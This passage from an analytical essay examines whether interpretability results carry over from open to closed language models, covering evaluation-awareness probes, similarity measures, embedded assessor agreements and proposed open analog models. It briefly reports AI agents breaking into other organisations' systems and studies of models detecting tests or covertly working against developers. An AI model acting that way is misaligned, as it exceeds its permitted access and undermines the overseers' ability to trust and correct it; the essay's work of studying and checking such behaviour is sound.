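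A control also casts doubt on the Llama result. A meaningless direction, calculated from shuffled labels, raised unsafe proposals by 46.5 points, more than the carried direction did. Subtracting the carried direction from Llama-3.1-70B lowered unsafe proposals by about 35 points, but the estimate ranged from 12 to 39 depending on which language model judged the responses.

### What a similarity score measures

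Other researchers compare activations directly, without carrying anything. Their usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). With $X$ and $Y$ defined as before,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

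Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, calculated this score for every pair among 14 open models, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average score was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. Findings about how models process their input should therefore carry over, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

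The measure can't support so direct an inference, as an invented example shows. Three models each process four prompts, and each activation has two numbers:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) | (1, −10) |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (−1, 10) |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (−1, −10) |

A and B score 0.9999 because their large first numbers match. But B's second number is unrelated to anything in A, so a tool that reads A's second number would be useless in B. A and C score only 0.02, but a linear map turns A into C exactly by dividing the first number by 10 and multiplying the second by 10, so any linear tool would carry over perfectly.

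Usama and Chang's own control supports the same point with real networks. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Untrained models have no refusal direction and store no facts, so a high score can't by itself show that two models share a mechanism.

The low figure is also hard to reconcile with other measurements. Elsewhere in the paper, Usama and Chang report an average of 0.917 for deep layers. Armstrong and colleagues found 0.84 three quarters of the way through their models and 0.76 at the last layer. The two teams used different prompts, and Armstrong and colleagues first scaled every activation to the same length. These differences may explain some of the gap between the papers, but they don't explain the gap within Usama and Chang's own results.

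The dividing point is questionable too. A probe can use signs that a problem is easy to predict that the model will answer correctly, long before the model has settled on an answer, so the layers after the dividing point are not necessarily where the model reasons. The study takes all its activations from the last token of the problem, before the model writes anything. It therefore provides little evidence about the written reasoning that current models do before they answer.

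Tools have transferred between models in later layers, where Usama and Chang would expect transfer to be difficult. Armstrong and colleagues applied their correctness and sentiment tools three quarters of the way through the target model's layers, and Bonás and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B near its last layer. But these results involve directions, which are much simpler than reasoning circuits, so they don't show that circuits transfer as well.

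In a different experiment, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the information the probes used, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. Two models can therefore represent the same thing without either relying on it much, and a tool that only reads activations would not reveal this.

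### Attention design

Models also differ in how their attention heads work. In the older design, multi-head attention, every head has its own components for finding and copying information. In grouped-query attention, several heads share some of these components, which saves memory. Usama and Chang switched off single heads in six models. Switching off the most important head changed 43% to 63% of answers in the four models they list as multi-head, and 20% in the two grouped-query models. They warn that findings from older designs may not apply to newer ones.

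Two of the four models classed as multi-head in that comparison are from the Qwen2.5 family, which uses grouped-query attention throughout, according to *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026). Reclassifying them gives a range of 20% to 63% for grouped-query models and 43% to 47% for multi-head models, so the contrast disappears.

Venkatesh's own results suggest the opposite. The study compared three sizes of Pythia, which has multi-head attention, with three sizes of Qwen2.5 on tasks such as recalling facts. On facts that all the models in a family knew, disabling a single head removed at least 80% of each Qwen model's accuracy, while the same loss in the Pythia models required disabling 50 to 135 heads. Because the two families also differ in training data and vocabulary, Venkatesh can't attribute the difference to attention alone.

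The comparison within Qwen2.5 is more informative, since only the size changes much. Disabling every head in the first layer reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the 0.5B model, but by more than 90% in the 1.5B and 7B models. A map of the smallest model's circuit would therefore have misled anyone working on the 1.5B model. However, these heads may not be specific to facts. In the two larger models, the first layer was also critical for a grammatical task, which is what we would expect if later layers needed its output for nearly everything.

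### Changing only the size of the model

Test awareness is a clearer example of how a measurement changes as models grow. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests in open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal grows with model size as a power law, which makes it possible to forecast the behaviour of larger models. They excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, arguing that they may have seen benchmark questions in training.

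In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with the same prompts on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. For Qwen and Gemma, the table shows the AUC of the best probe, how far through the model it was, and how often the model was right when asked whether a prompt was a test.

| Model | Best AUC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
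|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |

The 7B Qwen model scored 0.69, whereas extrapolating from the three smallest Qwen models would have given more than 0.79. In Gemma 2, the signal weakened as the models got larger. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions, although the checks could not rule out more general exposure to writing about AI evaluation.

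The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they tested different model generations, apart from the excluded Qwen models. But a law that holds for only some families can't reliably forecast results for a family nobody has measured. It is also doubtful that the probes measure awareness. The best probes for the two largest Qwen models were in the first few layers, where a model has barely begun to combine words, so these probes may only detect differences in vocabulary.

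Anthropic's 16% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore can't be used as an estimate for GPT-6 or Gemini. None of this affects whether Anthropic measured Opus 4.6 correctly, so a low figure for an open model would be no reason to doubt the 16%.

### From open models to frontier models

The largest model in these transfer and scaling studies has 72 billion parameters. Developers of closed models seldom publish their models' sizes, but some open models have several hundred billion parameters, and researchers have already used some of these to study emergent misalignment. Researchers could therefore extend the mapping experiments well beyond 72 billion parameters without any developer's help.

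Differences in training would remain. All 11 of Armstrong and colleagues' models use every parameter on every token, but Chaudhary and colleagues note that many frontier systems use only some of their parameters on each token. Frontier models also typically reason in writing before they answer. Bonás and colleagues switched this mode off in their Qwen models, and most of the other models in these studies are too old to have it.

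Testing more open models would be of limited help because, as Trott points out, the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones. Companies and research groups release models for their own reasons. A success rate across 110 pairs therefore doesn't give the probability that a tool will work on Claude. The 110 pairs also involve only 11 models, several from the same developer.

Outsiders also can't use a linear map to get around the lack of access, because they need the target's activations, $Y$, to fit $W$. Lee and colleagues' method requires the target's token vectors, which are part of its weights, and Bonás and colleagues also had to test steering strengths on the larger model. Armstrong and colleagues add that anyone who can read a model's activations could look for the direction in that model directly.

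Outsiders can map the jailbreak feature that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B onto any open model and test whether it causes misalignment there. Only OpenAI can test whether it corresponds to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, by running both models on the same public prompts and fitting a map between them.

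## Whether open releases strengthen or replace checks on closed models

Developers of closed models have published very different amounts of material, and outsiders have checked different things with it.

| Study | Model the claim is about | Model outsiders can open | Material released | Strongest outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | None | Paper, feature browser | OpenAI found similar kinds of features in GPT-4 |
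| Sparse autoencoders, 2024 | GPT-4 | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 autoencoders and training code, viewer for GPT-4 | Anthropic found similar kinds of features in Claude |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 and 2025 | Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | The same models | Autoencoders, transcoders, tutorials | New tests on Gemma 2 itself |
| Circuit tracing, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, later others | Papers, graph viewer, library for open models | Some of the same mechanisms in open models |
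| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | GPT-4o | Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | Prompts, grading instructions, code for the training data | The same behaviour in GPT-4o, similar features in open models |
| Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | Training code, trained NLAs for the open models | Tests of the open NLAs |
| Jacobian lens, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.6 27B and others | Code, demonstration on open models | Partial replication on Qwen |

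In the six closed-model cases, outsiders tested either the closed model's behaviour or the internals of a different model. None of them repeated an internal measurement on Claude or GPT. Only in the Gemma studies could outsiders repeat internal measurements on the model the claims were about, because people can download that model.

The closed-model cases differ in who picked the open model. Anthropic picked the four models for the open NLAs, Nanda's team picked Qwen 3.6 27B for the Jacobian lens, and several independent groups picked their own models for emergent misalignment. GPT-4o is the only closed model in the table that outsiders could alter, by paying to fine-tune it.

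### The case that open releases strengthen checks

Released code shows what researchers ran, which can differ from the method their paper describes. For example, Anthropic's released code for the Jacobian lens sums effects that the published formula averages. Someone with only the Claude paper would have had a slightly wrong description of the method and no way to find out.

An open version can also expose weaknesses that the closed version probably shares. For example, the open NLAs' texts contain false details, and the texts from Claude's NLAs probably do too, because Anthropic trained those NLAs with the same objective.

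Open releases also reduce the work needed for checks. In the commentary that Anthropic published with the Jacobian lens paper, Nanda says that fitting a lens takes roughly $n \times d$ backward passes, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $d$ is how many numbers an activation contains. A backward pass is the calculation that finds the slopes. If $d$ were 5,000, Anthropic's 1,000 prompts would take 5 million passes and the 25 prompts that Nanda's team used would take 125,000. A coding agent given the paper reproduced the method fairly well, though Nanda recommends checking such work carefully. The team relied heavily on two appendices, one detailing the method and one describing tests for whether a lens works.

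It's harder to say what failed replications have achieved. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed on Qwen, and nobody has established why. Failures like these are still useful if they suggest an experiment the developer can run on the closed model. For instance, Anthropic addressed the doubt about the France and Paris swaps with follow-up experiments on Claude, which Nanda found convincing.

Reviewers can also request experiments on a closed model without using an open one. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft had not shown that concepts enter Claude's J-space in an all-or-nothing way. According to their commentary, later analyses found that early layers represented both readings of ambiguous evidence, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one. This was a real test of the closed model, but Anthropic ran it and reported the result.

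An open release can include more than weights and tools. The research institute Ai2 publishes its models' training data and code. In September 2026 it described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used its open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. Outsiders can't do the same with Claude, Gemma or Qwen, because their developers keep the training text private.

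### The case that they take the place of checks

The opposing argument is that open releases draw research effort away from closed models. A researcher with three months to spare will study the model that is available. Over time, researchers publish dozens of papers on Gemma and Qwen, while the evidence about Claude still comes from one company. Readers may then treat the open-model papers as tests of Claude.

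Most published criticism of sparse autoencoders concerns Gemma Scope, and InfoQ mistook Gemma Scope 2 for a tool to interpret Gemini 3. Careful writers can also leave the wrong impression. Nanda, for example, described the mixed results on Qwen as a replication of the "core claims".

Open releases can replace checks on closed models only if those checks would otherwise be available. The researchers who tested Gemma Scope could not have tested Claude instead. Anthropic released no open tools with its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the lack of them did not give anyone more access to Claude's activations. The company has since made three paired releases and let outside evaluators into its offices. No case in the table shows a developer refusing access because an open version exists.

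The argument is stronger for policy. A legislator who believes an open stand-in is nearly as good as the closed model has less reason to demand access to the closed one. Upadhyay and colleagues, who want to make developers release small open counterparts of their models, list this among the risks of their own proposal. They answer that policymakers should present such releases as a complement to other rules, and that one successful safety law might make the next easier to pass, but they have no evidence for either outcome.

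Another worry is that the developer chooses both the stand-in model and the training recipe. The choice of model can decide the result, as the rhyme tests on Gemma 3 12B and 27B showed. The recipe also matters, and Anthropic used a much larger share of chat data for the open NLAs than for the Claude ones.

Anthropic may have chosen these models for ordinary reasons, such as their popularity and whether they fit on its hardware. Releasing the training code largely solves the problem anyway, because others can then pick a different model, as several groups did with the NLAs and the Jacobian lens. If a developer released only finished tools for one open model, outsiders would depend much more on its choice of model.

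### How much a successful replication should change your mind

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think a claim about Claude has a 60% chance of being true, and someone is about to test it on an open model. If the claim is true of Claude, the replication has a 70% chance of succeeding. It might fail because the open model is smaller or has learned another way to do the task. If the claim is false of Claude, the replication still has a 35% chance of succeeding, because the open model could work as described even though Claude doesn't.

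By Bayes' rule, a success raises your belief to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.35} = \frac{0.42}{0.56} = 0.75$$

and a failure lowers it to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.65} = \frac{0.18}{0.44} \approx 0.41$$

What matters is the ratio of the two chances of success, here 2 to 1. If the open model has little to do with Claude, the ratio falls towards 1 and the result tells you almost nothing. These are the figures for some other checks, all starting from a belief of 0.6:

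| Check | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly similar open model | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Less similar open model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| At least one success in three open models | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| New prompts on Claude itself | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

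The third row estimates how much it matters who chooses the model. It assumes that each of the three models has the same chances as the one in the first row, and that their results are independent. If a developer tries all three and publishes the one that worked, you should move only to 0.67, but you will move to 0.75 if you don't know about the other two. There's no sign that Anthropic did this, but a replicator can rule it out by naming the model in advance.

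Rhyme planning at the line break probably belongs near the second row. Most open models don't use the line break in this way, so failing to replicate the result in one more of them is weak evidence about Haiku. Emergent misalignment probably belongs nearer the first row, because it has appeared in several model families. These placements are guesses, because estimating the chances properly would require a set of closed-model claims that somebody has already checked, and no such set exists for the cases above.

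The last row shows why direct access is so valuable. One test with fresh prompts on the model in question changes your belief more than two independent successes on fairly similar open models, which together would bring it to about 0.86.

### Embedded assessors

The most direct way to check a closed model without publishing it is to let outsiders assess it from inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both began doing this in autumn 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems that summer. An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal models, records and staff.

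Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic gave similar reasons for keeping Claude 3 Sonnet closed, so in principle this arrangement suits interpretability well.

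OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. The table shows their tasks alongside the arrangement at Anthropic. The task descriptions are OpenAI's, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams |
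| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Judge the quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected tests |
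| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs using interpretability | Internal models and signals from training |

METR has the strongest publication rights at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

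OpenAI's terms for Transluce and Apollo Research differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce controls its report and takes no payment, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can repeat what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

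These terms came out of a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports.

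Critics' main objection is that the companies still decide what outsiders see. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains of narrow scopes, pre-approved interviewees and no access to the company's internal chat. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves the members of some assessment teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

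OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The reply is fair for a first pilot, but it doesn't commit the company to anything. Transluce's right to report refused requests may be worth more, because it at least lets readers learn that a request was refused.

### Does any assessor check interpretability results?

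None of the five assessments, as announced, includes rerunning a published interpretability study. The agreements may permit more than has been announced, but nobody has publicly committed to checking the toxic persona feature or the test-awareness figures.

Goodfire comes closest, because it is the only assessor assigned to use interpretability. But it will use its own platform to watch new training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it has promised to publish some findings as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* cites a report that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and notes that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire turned down a sale, reportedly because it saw more value in serving several developers. None of this makes its work unreliable,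 but a company that hopes to sell tools to AI developers isn't the ideal judge of whether their interpretability results are sound.

METR's position at Anthropic may be more promising because Anthropic's staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. If a risk report relied on the finding that Claude rarely suspects it is being tested during ordinary use, METR would have good reason to check the measurement and could ask to run the NLA on its own prompts.

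One of the exceptions to METR's access could hinder interpretability checks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details", customer data and privileged information among the things METR may have to redact. An interpretability check involves such architecture details, including which layer the tool reads and how long the activation vectors are, but a report on the check needn't publish them. Anthropic's own papers describe a layer as being, say, two thirds of the way through the model, and an outside report could do the same.

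Time may be the tighter limit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days investigating OpenAI on site. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing important details. Assessors who have only a few weeks to examine many urgent risks are unlikely to spend that time checking a paper on a less urgent topic, such as rhyming couplets.

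### Access to activations without the weights

A developer could instead keep the model on its own servers and let approved researchers query its activations. This is the grey-box access described earlier, and Neuronpedia offers something like it for open models. To check the Haiku rhyme result, an outsider might submit 25 new first lines with a target word for each. The server would add the feature for that word at the line break and return Haiku's second lines. None of the closed-model studies in the table came with such a service, though Golden Gate Claude was the closest to one.

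The terms of access would determine who controls publication, but there would be little to redact. For example, reporting that Haiku reached the target word in 18 of 25 poems would reveal no trade secrets.

Developers would most likely object that activations leak information. The number of entries in each one reveals the model's width, and Anthropic has declined to publish even Claude 3 Sonnet's overall size. Activations from the last layer are more sensitive, because anyone who collected enough of them, together with the next-token scores they produce, could solve for $W_U$, the part of the model's weights that maps these activations to scores. A competitor might also use large numbers of activations to train an imitation of the model.

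The service could avoid most of this by never sending out raw activations. A researcher who wanted to repeat the 113-dataset probing test on Claude could upload the labelled texts, have the server train the probes, and receive only the accuracy scores. Quotas and registration would limit abuse. Withholding the activations would rule out some exploratory work, since researchers often discover problems by looking at the raw data, but they could still check a specific published claim.

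Outsiders would still have to trust that the server was running the stated model with the stated tool. An embedded assessor could verify this once, and many researchers could then use the service. That would take far less of the assessor's time than rerunning each study.

### Small open "analog" models

Upadhyay and colleagues propose legally requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, a similar design, and the same training data and objectives. The company would also train it to imitate the larger model. The company would publish the analog's weights, a general description of the training data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation, under a licence that allows anyone to use them.

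Anyone could therefore inspect every part of the analog and publish what they found without needing permission. The large model would stay private, and even its size would be known only roughly, since an analog with 8 billion parameters could belong to a model with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

Anthropic has had to demonstrate its methods on Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models, which share neither Claude's training data nor its character. An open analog of Claude would improve on current paired releases by sharing much more of both.

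The proposal's estimated cost for an 8-billion-parameter analog is $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. This looks far too low for a model trained on the same data. The estimate includes $70,053 for 5,700 hours on one processor. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), those hours would be enough to train such a model on about 170 billion tokens if the processor sustained 400 trillion operations a second. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Training alone would cost around $6 million at that scale and the same prices, which is still small compared with what frontier developers spend.

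The main objection is that findings may not carry over from the small model to the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at frontier scale, and say that companies, academics and regulators should keep testing how well findings transfer and adjust the policy accordingly. But only the companies could run those tests on the large models, so the policy would still depend on access to the large models, which it was meant to make less necessary.

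Gemma 3 gives some idea of how serious the problem could be. The 1B model roughly fits the description of an analog, since it is about 4% of the size of the 27B model and comes from the same developer and generation. If Google had released only the 1B model, outsiders who studied it would have had no sign that the 27B model uses rhyme information at the line break.
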